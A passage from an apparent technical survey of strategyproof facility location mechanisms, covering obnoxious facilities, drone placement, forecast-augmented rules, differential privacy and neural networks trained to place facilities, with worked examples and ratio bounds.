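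Feigenbaum and Sethuraman (2014) proved in *Strategyproof Mechanisms for One-Dimensional Hybrid and Obnoxious Facility Location Models* that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower ratio. They first limit the number of sites such a rule can choose. If everyone else's reports are fixed, one user can move the facility among some set of places by changing her own report. The farthest of these places from her is always the leftmost or the rightmost, so a strategyproof rule must choose one of those two. She can then move her report to one end of the road without changing the outcome. After every user has done this in turn, all reports are at the ends and the facility is still in the same place. With *n* users, the rule therefore has at most 2ⁿ possible sites, and a theorem by Ibara and Nagamochi reduces this number to two.

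Suppose the two sites are 0 and 10, with half of the users at each, and the rule chooses 10. Now let the users at 0 move to just left of 5. They still prefer the facility at 10, and they could get it by reporting 0, so the rule must still choose 10. The total distance to 10 is then a third of the total distance to 0. The same argument works for any other pair of sites.

A planner who wants to protect the user closest to the facility does even worse. If there is a user at each of the two sites, the facility will be at distance zero from one of them, although another place would have kept it away from everyone, so the ratio is infinite. *Obnoxious Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2025) also measures the harm to a user as the length of the road minus her distance from the facility. By that measure, majority voting has a ratio of only 2 for the worst-off user. If there are users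 on both sides of 5, any place is within 5 of somebody, so the greatest harm is always at least 5, and it is never more than 10. Both measures rank the possible places in the same order, so the ratios differ only because the measures put zero in different places.

Lotteries help with total distance. Cheng and Zhou describe a lottery that builds at one end or the other, with odds that depend on the number of users on each side. For users at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10, it builds at 0 with probability 16/37 and at 10 with probability 21/37. This lottery's ratio is 1.5, and Feigenbaum and Sethuraman proved that no truthful lottery can guarantee a ratio below 2/√3 ≈ 1.155. Voting between two suitable places still has a ratio of 3 on trees and rings, and a deterministic rule achieves 4 on any road network.

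### A drone that interferes

Xu and colleagues apply the same kind of vote to an unwanted drone. The users vote separately on each axis, and the drone goes to one of the four corners of the field. A user's benefit is the α-th power of her distance from the drone, multiplied by her weight.

The paper gives a ratio of 5 · 2^((α−2)/2), which is correct only for α = 2, because one step of the proof replaces 1 + 2^α with 5. Suppose slightly more than half of the users are just short of the centre of the field and the rest are at the far corner. The vote sends a low-flying drone to that far corner, so only the users near the centre benefit, each by about r^α, where *r* is half the diagonal. If the drone went to the opposite corner, the users near the centre would benefit by about the same amount and the others by (2r)^α each. The ratio is therefore about 1 + 2^α, which is 17 for α = 4, where the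 formula gives 10. With the step corrected, the proof gives (1 + 2^α) · 2^((α−2)/2), or 34 for α = 4.

The results of Chan and colleagues imply that the ratio on a line is exactly 1 + 2^α and that no deterministic strategyproof rule can improve on it. When α = 1, this is the ratio of 3 for total distance.

By this standard, a planner would do better to ignore the reports and send the drone to a random corner. The best place is always a corner, so a random one gives at least a quarter of the highest total benefit on average, whatever α is. But the vote does much better in many ordinary crowds. For α = 2, the best end of each axis depends on which side of the midpoint the mean is on, while the vote depends on the median. If the mean and median are on the same side of the midpoint on each axis, the vote almost always picks the best corner when there are many users.

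Xu and colleagues state this result for all asymmetric distributions, but their proof works only if the mean and the median are on the same side of the midpoint. If 60 per cent of users live near 4 on a road from 0 to 10 and 40 per cent live near 10, the median is 4 and the mean is 6.4. With many users, the vote almost always sends the drone to 10, even though the average squared distance is only 21.6 there and 49.6 at 0. If the distribution is symmetric, the vote may still choose the wrong end, but the two ends are almost equally good.

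Some users want a facility far away but still need its service. Cheng and Zhou model this by requiring every user to be within the facility's range. On a 10 km road with a range of 8 km, the planner can hold the vote between the 2 km and 8 km points, since a facility at either one covers the whole road. The range limit raises the approximation ratio from 3 to 4.33.

### Users who hide what they want

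Feigenbaum and Sethuraman give the example of a transit station, which people without cars want nearby and car owners want far away because of the noise and traffic. The planner doesn't know where a user lives or which kind she is. In their model, the road runs from 0 to 10. A user who dislikes the station gets a benefit equal to her distance from it, and a user who wants it gets 10 minus her distance.

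The planner can still let users vote between the ends. It counts a user in the left half as a vote for 0 if she wants the station nearby and for 10 if she dislikes it, and does the reverse for a user in the right half. Lying about her location, her wishes or both can only switch her vote to the end she likes less. The worst-case ratio is 3, the same as when everyone dislikes the station. A lottery lowers it to 23/13 ≈ 1.77 by building at the winning end with probability 12/23, at the losing end with probability 8/23 and in the middle with probability 3/23.

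Suppose the users at 0 and 10 dislike the station, and those at 1, 4 and 7 want it. In a vote between the two ends, 0 wins by three votes to two, for a total benefit of 28. The best place is 4, where the total would be 34. A vote between the ends suits a facility that most people dislike, but if everybody wants the station and lives at 5, the vote puts it 5 kilometres from all of them.

If the planner knows where people live and they can hide only their wishes, it can simply choose the best place. The survey by Chan and colleagues credits this result to Zou and Li. Let u(y) be a user's benefit with the station at *y*, and S(y) the total benefit of the others. If she lies about her wishes, the planner reverses the sign of *u*, apart from a constant. It then chooses y′, which maximises S − u, instead of y*, which maximises S + u. So

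S(y*) + u(y*) ≥ S(y′) + u(y′) and S(y′) − u(y′) ≥ S(y*) − u(y*).

Adding these gives u(y*) ≥ u(y′), so she cannot gain by lying. In the example, the user at 10 is 6 away from the station at 4. If she pretends to want it nearby, the planner moves it to 7, which is only 3 away from her.

A town hall with a register of addresses is in this position if people care about the distance to their homes. Li, Plaxton and Sinha (2021), in *The Obnoxious Facility Location Game with Dichotomous Preferences*, studied users with known homes on a road, each of whom dislikes some facilities and is indifferent to the rest. For up to three facilities, the planner can reach the highest total benefit with a group-strategyproof rule, under which no group can lie in a way that helps all its members. If the rule must also prevent lies that help some members of a group and harm none, the best possible ratio for one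 facility is 5/3.

For drones, Xu and colleagues combine both kinds of user in the same way, with a vote on each axis. They give a ratio of 2^(3α/2), which is 8 for α = 2 and 64 for α = 4. At α = 2, the exact value is 5, as for a drone that everyone dislikes. One can check this by pairing each outvoted user with a user from the majority, because no location would give the two together more than five times what they get at the chosen end.

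The evidence for this rule on large crowds comes only from simulations, with α = 2, lopsided crowds and more users who disliked the drone than wanted it. The vote chose the best corner more often as the number of users grew, and fewer users were needed when the crowd was more lopsided or a larger share disliked the drone. The result depends on a majority disliking the drone. When most users want it, the best place is usually inside the field, and the vote never places it there.

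### Several drones

If there are several drones, all users dislike all of them, and α = 2, Xu and colleagues place half of the drones in one corner and half in the opposite corner, without asking users for any information. The ratio is 2 for an even number of drones and 2k/(k − 1) for an odd number *k*, which is 3 for three drones. Placing two unwanted facilities at opposite ends of a line also gives a ratio of 2 for total distance. *Constrained Truthful Obnoxious Two-Facility Location with Optional Preferences* (2024) proves that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below √3 ≈ 1.73 when the planner may build only at listed sites.

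A user may also want one drone nearby and another far away. The planner always sends the two drones to opposite ends of each axis and lets the users vote on which drone goes to which end. Users who want both drones near, or both far away, have no vote because the two arrangements are equally good for them. This rule has a ratio of 4 when α = 2.

To place *k* drones that everyone wants nearby, Xu and colleagues use evenly spaced percentiles of the reported locations on each axis. This mechanism is strategyproof, but they don't give an approximation ratio for it. For low-flying drones, the ratio can't be finite, for the same reason as when two facilities are placed at percentiles on a line.

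### Users who need only some of the facilities

Suppose a town must open a school and a clinic on two different plots from a fixed list. Some users need only one facility and others need both. A user's cost is her total distance to the facilities she needs. The planner knows who needs what, but not where people live.

For a single facility on a line, having to choose from a list of plots raises the best deterministic ratio from 1 to 3. With two facilities that cannot share a plot, the best ratio is 7. An earlier paper gave a rule that achieves this ratio, and *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (Kanellopoulos and Voudouris, 2026) proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule does better.

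The proof uses three plots, at 0, 1 and just over 2, with two users who need only the school and two who need only the clinic. In the first case, both school users live at 1 and the clinic users live at 0 and just over 0.5. With the school at 1 and the clinic at 0, the total distance is about 0.5. If the clinic goes anywhere else, the total is at least about 3.5, seven times as much, so a rule with a ratio below 7 must put the clinic at 0. In the second case, the school users are still at 1, but the clinic users live just below 1.5 and at the third plot. By the same calculation, the clinic must go to the third plot.

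If all four users live at 1, Kanellopoulos and Voudouris show that one of the two facilities must go there. If the clinic goes there, we can keep the school users at 1 and let only the clinic users' reports vary. The clinic then goes to the median of the plots nearest to the two clinic users and one phantom, much as in Moulin's theorem. In the first town, the nearest plots are 0 and 1, so the clinic goes to 0 only if the phantom is at 0. In the second town, the nearest plots are 1 and the third one, so the phantom must be at the third plot, but it cannot be at both. If the school goes to 1 instead, the same argument works with the two facilities swapped.

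Swapping the facilities in the two towns gives four towns in all. Every deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio of about 7 or more in at least one of them and at least 1 in the others, so its average ratio is about 10/4 = 2.5 or more. A universally strategyproof lottery picks among such rules at random, so its average is also about 2.5 or more, and its ratio must be at least that high in one of the towns.

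The best lottery they found has a ratio of at most 3. It draws one of three procedures, with odds that depend only on how many users need each facility:

- It picks a random user who needs only the school and puts the school on the plot nearest to her. It then picks a random user who needs the clinic and puts the clinic on the nearest remaining plot.
- It does the same with the clinic first.
- It picks a random user who needs both and uses the two plots nearest to her, with a coin toss to decide which facility goes where.

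If the three groups are equally large, each procedure has probability 1/3. Within a group, users near the middle are more likely to be picked than those at the ends. In the first two procedures, the users who influence the first facility don't need the second one, and those who influence the second cannot change which plots remain, so nobody gains by lying.

On a line, lotteries of this kind do not improve the guarantee for the worst-off user, because the best ratio is 3 with or without them. On general road networks, users can rank the plots in any order, depending on the distances, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. With n users, the best deterministic ratio for total distance is then 2n − 1, while a universally strategyproof lottery achieves a ratio of at most 4 for any n.

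## Can forecasts or past data about locations reduce the loss?

Before asking people where they are, a planner often has a census, phone records or a statistical model that may help it predict a good site. If it builds there regardless of what people report, nobody can gain by lying, but nothing limits the loss if the forecast is wrong.

In *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022) looked for strategyproof rules that use both a forecast of the best site and the users' reports. They judge a rule by its consistency, which is its approximation ratio when the forecast is right, and its robustness, which is the ratio it guarantees however wrong the forecast is. A rule that ignores the forecast has the same value for both. Always building at the forecast site gives a consistency of 1 and an infinite robustness.

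### A forecast of the best site

On a line, the median already minimises total distance, so a forecast can only help a planner with a different goal, such as minimising the distance to the farthest user. The planner builds at the forecast if it lies between the outermost reports, and otherwise at the report nearest to it. For users at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10, a correct forecast of 5 puts the facility at 5. A forecast of 30 puts it at 10, which leaves the user at 0 twice as far away as necessary. The ratio of the farthest user's distance to the smallest possible is 1 when the forecast is correct (the consistency) and at most 2 for any forecast (the robustness). Without a forecast, no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, so using the forecast does not make the worst case worse.

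This rule is one of Moulin's medians, with all n − 1 phantoms at the forecast. It is strategyproof because the planner fixes the forecast before anyone reports.

In the plane, a forecast can also reduce the total distance. Agrawal and colleagues add *cn* copies of the forecast to the *n* reports and take the coordinate-wise median of the combined list. The planner chooses *c* between 0 and 1 according to how much it trusts the forecast. The copies are again phantoms on each axis, so a user still can't bring the facility closer to her by lying.

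A few copies of the forecast can greatly reduce the total distance. In the town with 50 users at (10, 0), 50 at (0, 10) and one at (0, 0), the plain coordinate-wise median is (0, 0), which gives a total distance of 1,000. If the forecast is (5, 5), very close to the best site, two copies are enough to move the facility there and reduce the total to 714.

The guarantees for total distance are

consistency = √(2c² + 2)/(1 + c) and robustness = √(2c² + 2)/(1 − c).

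| *c* | Copies for 200 users | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 1.29 | 1.58 |
| 0.25 | 50 | 1.17 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 1.01 | 7.07 |

Two example towns, each with 200 users, reach the limits for c = 0.5. In the first, 75 users live 3 kilometres west of a crossroads, 75 live 3 kilometres east of it and 50 live in a village 1 kilometre north of it. The best site is the village, where the users' total distance is 474 kilometres. Even if the forecast is correct, the rule builds at the crossroads, where the total is 500. In the second, 25 users live 1 kilometre west of the crossroads, 25 live 1 kilometre east and 150 live in a village 3 kilometres north. The best site is again the village, with a total of 158 kilometres. If the forecast is the crossroads, the rule builds there and the total is 500. Without the forecast,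 the coordinate-wise median would choose the village.

To cover forecasts that are partly wrong, Agrawal and colleagues measure the error η as the distance between the forecast and the best site, divided by the users' average distance from the best site. Moving the forecast moves the facility by at most the same distance, so the ratio is at most the consistency plus η. With c = 0.5, this bound is lower than the plain rule's 1.41 as long as η is below 0.36. If users live 10 kilometres from the best site on average, the forecast has to be within 3.6 kilometres of it.

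No deterministic strategyproof rule that treats users alike can combine the same consistency with a lower robustness. Every such rule with a finite ratio is a coordinate-wise median with n − 1 phantoms. To do well in towns like the first one, the rule must skew its phantoms towards the forecast, which causes the loss in towns like the second.

For the maximum distance in the plane, using n − 1 copies of the forecast gives a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. Suppose three users live 1 kilometre from a central point, one to the north, one to the east and one to the south-west. If the forecast is 1 kilometre north and 1 kilometre east of the centre, the facility goes there, 2.41 kilometres from the third user. Agrawal and colleagues proved that any deterministic strategyproof rule that treats users alike and has a consistency below 2 has a robustness of at least 2.41, so relaxing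 the consistency from 1 to a value still below 2 cannot improve the robustness.

Barak keeps the copies but rotates the axes by a random angle before taking the median. For total distance, this improves both guarantees if *c* is below about 0.118. At *c* = 0.1, they fall from 1.29 and 1.58 to 1.27 and 1.56. But random axes already guarantee 1.27 without a forecast, so a planner relying on the proven guarantees has no reason to use the forecast with so few copies. At *c* = 0.5, the guarantees stay at 1.05 and 3.16, and rotating the axes improves the bound only for errors above about 0.6. For those errors the bound is at least 1.66, which is worse than the 1.27 guaranteed without a forecast.

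### Forecasts of where each user is

A planner may have an old census that lists an address for every user, though some users have since moved, perhaps a long way. Barak, Gupta and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *MAC Advice for Facility Location Mechanism Design*, assume that a share δ of these forecasts may be wrong by any amount and that the rest are right. The planner can then ignore users' reports and build at the geometric median of the forecast locations. Users' total distance to the facility is at most 1 + 4δ/(1 − 2δ) times the lowest possible.

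To derive this, let *m* be the best site for the true locations, *m′* the best site for the forecasts and *D* the distance between them. Moving the facility from *m* to *m′* adds at least *D* minus twice her distance from *m* to the trip of each user whose forecast is right. It shortens the distance to each wrong forecast by at most *D*. Since *m′* is the best site for the forecasts, the savings must cover the additions:

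(1 − δ)nD − 2C ≤ δnD,

where *C* is the lowest possible total distance. So *D* is at most 2C/((1 − 2δ)n). For the forecasts, *m′* is no worse than *m*. The true total can therefore be higher at *m′* only because of the δn wrong forecasts, and each of them accounts for at most 2D. Together that is at most 4δC/(1 − 2δ).

If 1 per cent of the forecasts are wrong, the total distance is at most 1.04 times the lowest possible. This limit rises to 1.22 at 5 per cent and 1.5 at 10 per cent. Actual losses can come close to it. Suppose 46 of 100 users live in one village and 54 in another, but the census still lists five of the 54 in the first village. The census then shows 51 users in the first village, so the planner builds there, and the total distance is 54/46 ≈ 1.17 times the lowest possible, close to the limit of 1.22.

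In the plane, the forecasts alone give a better guarantee than the coordinate-wise median if fewer than 8.6 per cent of them are wrong. The threshold is 6 per cent if the median uses random axes. The planner has to judge the share of wrong forecasts in advance, because if it estimated the share by comparing forecasts with reports, users could influence which rule it applies.

The forecasts may also be much worse than the planner assumed. To guard against this, the planner can draw the smallest rectangle with north–south and east–west sides that contains every reported location, then move the chosen site to the nearest point in it. The mechanism is still strategyproof, and the ratio grows at most in proportion to the number of users, however bad the forecasts are.

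With two facilities, one wrong forecast can ruin the result. If half of the users live at 0 and half at 1, nobody has to travel when the facilities are at those points. But if the forecasts wrongly place one user at 1,000,000, the best pair of sites for them includes that point, and half of the users have no facility nearby. Barak and colleagues therefore use the forecasts only for the first facility, which they place near the centre of the larger group. They then choose the second from the users' reported locations, as the Proportional mechanism does.

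On a line, this rule has a ratio of 3.6 plus a term that grows with δ. That was an improvement in 2024, but the mixture of two lotteries that Jia analysed now achieves 3.519 without forecasts.

Forecasts help more if every facility must serve a sizeable share of the users. For example, if each of two facilities should serve at least 30 per cent of users and 1 per cent of the forecasts are wrong, placing both using only the forecasts, and allowing a slightly lower minimum share, keeps users' total distance to at most 1.33 times the lowest possible on any road network.

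### Forecasts and lotteries

A planner who wants to protect the farthest user on a line can choose between two good rules. The lottery over the two ends and the halfway point has a ratio of 1.5 whatever the forecast, so its consistency and robustness are both 1.5. The rule with all phantoms at the forecast has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of 2. Choosing between the rules with a fair coin gives a consistency of 1.25 and a robustness of 1.75. Consistency and robustness add up to 3 in all three cases. *Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions* (Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami, 2024) proves that no truthful lottery can have a sum below 3, even with a forecast of every user's location.

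A user can make a wrong forecast look right. Suppose the users are at 0 and 10, the forecast puts them at 0 and 20, and a truthful rule has consistency κ and robustness ρ. If the user at 10 reports 20, the forecast appears correct. The best site for these reports is 10, her true location, so the facility must be within 10(κ − 1) of it on average. If instead only the user at 0 lies and reports −10, the best site is 0, and the facility must be within 10(ρ − 1) of it on average. Because the rule is truthful, neither user can gain from these lies. When both are honest, the facility must therefore be within 10(κ − 1) of the user at 10 and within 10(ρ − 1) of the user at 0, on average. These two average distances add up to at least 10, so κ + ρ is at least 3.

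Knowing almost everyone's location may not help at all. Balkanski and colleagues show that if the planner knows every location except that of the user at one end, the best possible ratios can still be 2 without a lottery and 1.5 with one.

In the plane, the forecast names the users who would be farthest from the best site but gives no locations. A planner might well know who lives on the edge of town without knowing exactly where. The planner selects at most three of the named users and applies the Centroid mechanism, the coin toss between the mean and a random report, to those users only. If the forecast names the right people, the ratio is at most 1.67 for any number of users, whereas without a forecast it approaches 2 as the number of users grows. Even if the forecast is wrong, the ratio never exceeds 2.

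### When the planner knows the distribution

A planner may not know where any particular user is but still know how users are distributed along a road. Auricchio and Zhang (2024), in *The k-Facility Location Problem Via Optimal Transport*, assume that each user's location is drawn independently from a known distribution. They compare a rule's expected total distance with the expected lowest possible total.

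Percentile rules place *k* facilities at fixed percentiles of the reported locations. They are strategyproof even if the planner has the wrong distribution of user locations, so a mistake affects the distances but gives users no reason to lie. Some arrangements of users make the worst-case approximation ratio infinite, but for any given distribution there is a set of percentiles whose ratio approaches 1 as the number of users grows.

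The proof uses optimal transport, the theory of how to move one distribution onto another over the least total distance. The users' average distance to the nearest of *k* facilities equals the smallest average distance needed to move them all onto those *k* points. A large sample of *n* users closely resembles the distribution it comes from, and its percentiles differ from the distribution's by an amount of order 1/√n. The planner can therefore work out the best sites for the distribution beforehand and announce the percentiles at which they lie.

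The best arrangement puts each facility at the median of the users it serves, with the border between two neighbouring facilities halfway between them. For two facilities on a road where users are evenly spread, the best sites are the 25th and 75th percentiles. If the population thins out exponentially from one end, the facility in the denser part serves two-thirds of the users. The best sites are then at percentiles 33.3 and 83.3, the middle of the lower two-thirds and the middle of the upper third. These percentiles depend only on the distribution's shape, so they are the same for a road of 1 kilometre or 100.

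Using the 25th and 75th percentiles on the exponential road would make the total distance about 4 per cent longer than necessary in a large town. Auricchio and Zhang show more generally that the loss from assuming the wrong distribution is at most proportional to the farthest any part of it would have to move to match the right one.

Percentile rules tuned to the distribution of users' locations do much better than the Proportional mechanism. With two facilities on an evenly settled road, the Proportional mechanism's total distance is about 1.39 times the lowest possible. Percentile rules also work for four or more facilities. Nobody has found a truthful lottery for that many facilities that keeps the ratio of total distance to the lowest possible bounded as the town grows.

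But the guarantee depends on users' locations being drawn independently. Suppose the planner expects 30 per cent of users to live on a new housing estate outside town, and places facilities at the 35th and 85th percentiles. If the developer goes bankrupt and only 10 per cent live there, both facilities end up in the old town. A larger population would not average out this error, because the bankruptcy affects many users at once. The proofs also require a distribution with no gaps between populated areas.

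Less is known about the plane. A planner can choose percentiles on each axis separately, but *Mechanism Design for Locating Facilities with Capacities with Insufficient Resources* (2024), which studies facilities with limited capacity, found that most of its results for a line don't hold in the plane. For a single facility, Barak cites a result by Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi that for some distributions the coordinate-wise median does better if the planner first rotates the axes by 45 degrees.

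### Forecasts made from past reports

The most obvious source of a forecast is users' previous reports. Barak's proof that the rule with copies is truthful assumes the forecast is independent of the current reports, and a forecast based on past reports violates this assumption if the same people report again.

Suppose a planner chooses a new site for a mobile clinic every year and wants to keep the farthest user's distance to it as short as possible. The planner places the clinic at the forecast if the forecast lies between the outermost reports. This year's forecast, from a census, is 5, and next year's will be the midpoint of this year's outermost reports. If the users at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10 report honestly, the clinic stands at 5 in both years.

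Now the user at 10 reports 20 this year. The forecast of 5 still lies between the outermost reports, so the clinic stays at 5 and the lie does her no harm. Next year's forecast is 10. She then reports her true location and the clinic is placed there, so the rule is strategyproof within each year but not over both years. The user at 0 can respond by reporting −10 this year, which brings next year's forecast back to 5, and the two can keep exaggerating in turn, as they did under the mean.

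Forecasts of individual locations have the same weakness. If the planner builds at the geometric median of last year's reports, a user can manipulate next year's site by lying this year, just as she could manipulate the geometric median directly. The planner can avoid this by using data that users cannot easily change, or reports from people who will not use the facility. In a large town, the planner could also use past reports only to estimate the distribution of locations. One person among thousands hardly changes a percentile, although she would still have some incentive to lie.

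Some uses of past reports are safer. Suppose the planner places the clinic at the median every year and, to avoid long moves, adds a few copies of last year's site to the list of reported locations. If nobody moves house, a user cannot gain by lying, because a lie can only push this year's site away from her, and the copies would then pull next year's site in the same direction. She might gain if she expects many neighbours to move past her to the other side, because pushing this year's site farther away would then keep next year's closer to her.

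Most research on repeated placement has studied a different problem, "dynamic facility reallocation", in which facilities that are already open must move as circumstances change. Jia lists papers on it by Fotakis and colleagues (2019) and by de Keijzer and Wojtczak (2022).

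## What is gained by tolerating a small incentive to lie?

If 1,000 users live along a 10-kilometre road and the planner builds at the mean of their reports, one user can move the facility by at most 10 metres by lying. Few people would bother to lie for that. A planner who accepts such a small incentive to lie can choose among many more rules than one who insists on strategyproofness.

The usual measure is a user's regret, the most she could gain by lying:

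regretᵢ(x) = |f(x) − xᵢ| − min |f(x′ᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − xᵢ|,

where the minimum runs over all reports x′ᵢ she could send. With several facilities, the distances are to the nearest one, and for a lottery they are averages. A rule is approximately strategyproof with tolerance δ if no user's regret exceeds δ for any list of locations. The tolerance is 10 metres for the mean on this road and zero for a strategyproof rule. Fullerton and colleagues instead limit the factor by which a lie can shorten a user's distance, so for them a cut from 10 metres to 1 is as serious as a cut from 10 kilometres to 1.

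Small incentives to lie can increase the total distance a lot if many users act on them. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 users live at 0 and 200 live at 2. If all are honest, the facility goes at the mean, 0.4. A single user at 2 who reports 10 brings it only 8 metres closer. But if all 200 report 10, the facility moves to 2, where they live, and the total distance rises from 640 to 1,600 kilometres.

Many papers report average regret, which is a weaker guarantee than a tolerance. Under a tolerance of 9 metres, a user can't gain more than that by lying, wherever she and the others live. If the regret is instead an average of 9 metres over randomly drawn towns, she could gain 1.8 kilometres in one town in 200 and nothing in the others. The average does limit how common large gains are, since she can gain more than 100 metres in at most 9 per cent of towns. That may be enough for a planner who will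 use the rule in many towns, but it is little assurance to a user who already knows which town she lives in.

### Limiting the effect of one report

*Intro to Differential Privacy for Game Theorists, and Digital Goods Auctions* (Roth, 2014) describes differential privacy as a constraint on algorithms that limits the harm people face when a computation uses their data. The constraint requires enough randomness that no single person's data changes the probability of any result by much. *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (McSherry and Talwar, 2007) pointed out that this also weakens the incentive to lie.

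A lottery over sites is ε-differentially private if, for every site *s* and any two lists of reports *x* and *x′* that differ in one user's report,

Pr[f(x) = s] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(x′) = s].

With ε = 0.1, changing one report can raise the probability that a site is chosen by at most about a tenth, for example from 20 to 22 per cent.

To see why the gain from lying is limited, let *C* be a user's average distance when she is honest. If she lies, each site is still chosen with at least e^(−ε) times its former probability, so her average distance is at least e^(−ε)C. Lying therefore saves her at most (1 − e^(−ε))C, which is less than εC. The same argument works for any nonnegative quantity that a user wants to minimize, so it also covers a user who minds hills more than distance.

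McSherry and Talwar add that such rules resist coalitions and can be used repeatedly. If *k* users lie together, the factor becomes e^(kε), so with ε = 0.01 a group of ten can cut its members' average distances by at most 9.5 per cent. With ε = 0.1 and 200 liars, the limit is almost 100 per cent, which offers no useful protection. If a planner uses this year's reports again next year, users can gain by lying even when each year's rule is exactly truthful on its own. If both years' lotteries are ε-private, a lie this year saves a user at most a fraction of about 2ε of her total distance over the two years.

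To choose a site privately, the planner can use McSherry and Talwar's exponential mechanism. It lists the possible sites and gives each a probability proportional to

exp(−ε · SC(s, x) / (2L)),

where SC(s, x) is the total distance from *s* to the reported locations and *L* is the length of the road. One false report changes SC/L by at most 1. It therefore changes a site's weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2) and the sum of all weights by at most the same factor, which together give e^ε.

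Suppose a 10-kilometre road has a possible site at every whole kilometre, and equal numbers of users live at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10. The best site is 4. With ε = 0.1, the lottery gives these results.

| Users | Chance of building at 4 | Average total distance above the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11% | 22% |
| 500 | 29% | 8.5% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 0.1% |

The median would choose 4 every time and is exactly truthful, so the lottery is pointless for this task. It becomes useful with several facilities, where good truthful rules are scarce. The planner then lists combinations of sites instead of single sites. Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, give a bound that holds for any number of facilities. With *n* honest users and |S| combinations, the average distance exceeds the lowest possible by at most

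(4L/(nε)) · ln(nε|S|/2).

Four facilities on the eleven sites can be arranged in 11⁴ = 14,641 ways. With a million users and ε = 0.1, the loss is at most 8 metres per user, and a lie can shorten a user's distance by up to 9.5 per cent. With ε = 0.01, the loss can reach 72 metres per user, but a lie can shorten a user's distance by at most 1 per cent.

This error is additive. The approximation ratio is infinite, because the lottery sometimes builds elsewhere even when everyone lives at one site.

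### Giving users a reason to be honest

When a user's report hardly affects where the facility goes, she gains little by lying but also loses little. In the town of 500 users, a user at 7 can gain only about 35 centimetres by reporting 10. A user at 10 who reports 0, her worst possible lie, ends up only 29 metres further from the facility on average. Nissim and colleagues object that under McSherry and Talwar's mechanisms every report is approximately best, so honesty has no particular advantage.

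Lying can even be a person's best choice whatever everyone else does. In an example by Nissim and colleagues, a seller can charge 0.5 or 1 for a digital good that every buyer values at slightly more than 1. The seller uses an exponential mechanism, which is more likely to pick the price with the higher revenue. Each buyer can make the low price slightly more likely by announcing 0.5, so they all do best to announce it, and the seller earns about half of what it could.

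Their remedy is to mix the private lottery with a rule that punishes liars. With a small probability *q*, the planner ignores the reports when choosing sites, picks two neighbouring sites at random and puts at least one facility on each. Every user must then use the facility nearest to her reported location. If a user at 3 reports 5 and the planner picks sites 3 and 4, she has to travel to 4, although there is a facility at her home. This requires at least two facilities, because with one, all users go to the same facility whatever they report.

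If the road has length 1 and *m* gaps between neighbouring sites, every lie leaves the user at least 1/m worse off for at least one of the *m* possible pairs. The average loss from lying is therefore at least q/m². A user can gain at most 2ε by lying in the private lottery, so honesty is strictly best if *q* exceeds 2εm². Random dictatorship would be a poor substitute for this punishment, because a user's report would then matter only with probability 1/n.

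The mixture is exactly truthful, and its loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but the constants are large. For two facilities and eleven sites on the 10-kilometre road, Nissim and colleagues' formula allows a loss of 2.2 kilometres per user with a million users. If the users are evenly spread over the sites, their average distance to the nearest facility is 1.4 kilometres with the best pair of sites and 2.3 kilometres with facilities at the two ends. The formula's guarantee is therefore worse than the result of opening at the two ends in this town, and the guaranteed loss falls to about 250 metres only with 100 million users. The real loss may be much smaller, as it is for the exponential mechanism alone.

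If users can live anywhere on the road, the remedy no longer makes exact honesty best, because it penalizes very small lies too little. Nissim and colleagues prove only that large lies are worse for a user than the truth, with a loss of order n^(−1/3) ln n. For a million users, their bound exceeds the length of the road.

### Training a neural network to place facilities

In 2018, Golowich, Narasimhan and Parkes tried to find rules with machine learning in *Deep Learning for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design*. They assumed that the planner knows how users' locations are distributed and wants a low average distance, and they trained two kinds of neural network on randomly drawn towns.

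MoulinNet places each facility by a generalised median. Such a median can have a separate fixed point for every set of users, so the network computes these points instead of storing all 2ⁿ of them. Training only moves the points, and wherever they are, a lie cannot bring any facility closer to the liar, so the rule is exactly truthful at every stage of training.

RegretNet-nm can compute the sites from the reports with any formula that its four layers of 40 units can express. Its training minimises average distance plus a penalty for regret, and the penalty rises as long as regret remains. To estimate regret with little computation, Golowich and colleagues draw five locations for a user. They treat each in turn as her true location and the other four as lies, so five runs of the network test 20 lies.

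They compared both networks with the best percentile rule. The table converts their results for five uniformly distributed users to metres on a 10-kilometre road. Regret is the average for the user with the most to gain from lying.

| Facilities | Best percentile rule | MoulinNet | RegretNet-nm | Regret of RegretNet-nm | Lowest possible with known locations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,010 | 2,010 | 3 | 2,000 |
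| 2 | 833 | 837 | 833 | 3 | 708 |
| 3 | 335 | 353 | 376 | 9 | 278 |
| 4 | 171 | 188 | 177 | 24 | 83 |

Tolerating some regret gained nothing here, because the exactly truthful percentile rule was at least as good in every row. With four facilities, the learned rules' regret is about a seventh of the average distance, although Golowich and colleagues call these rules "essentially strategy-proof".

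The networks did better when users had unequal weights. With three facilities and nine users, two of whom had five times the weight of the others, the best percentile rule gave a weighted average distance of 560 metres and the best rule with fixed dictators gave 530. MoulinNet reached 430, and RegretNet-nm reached 410 with a regret of 5 metres. Most of the improvement came from MoulinNet, which is a better truthful rule, and giving up exact truthfulness reduced the average by only another 20 metres. When users' locations depended on one another, RegretNet-nm beat the percentile rule by 12 metres in one test and matched a dictatorial rule in another.

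Golowich and colleagues also looked for lies that still benefited a user, which the average regret does not reveal. They fixed all reports but one and plotted where the three facilities went as the remaining user changed hers. In the worst of 40 sampled cases for one user, if she lived at 0.06 on a road of length 1, she could get a facility at her home by reporting a point between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Later searches

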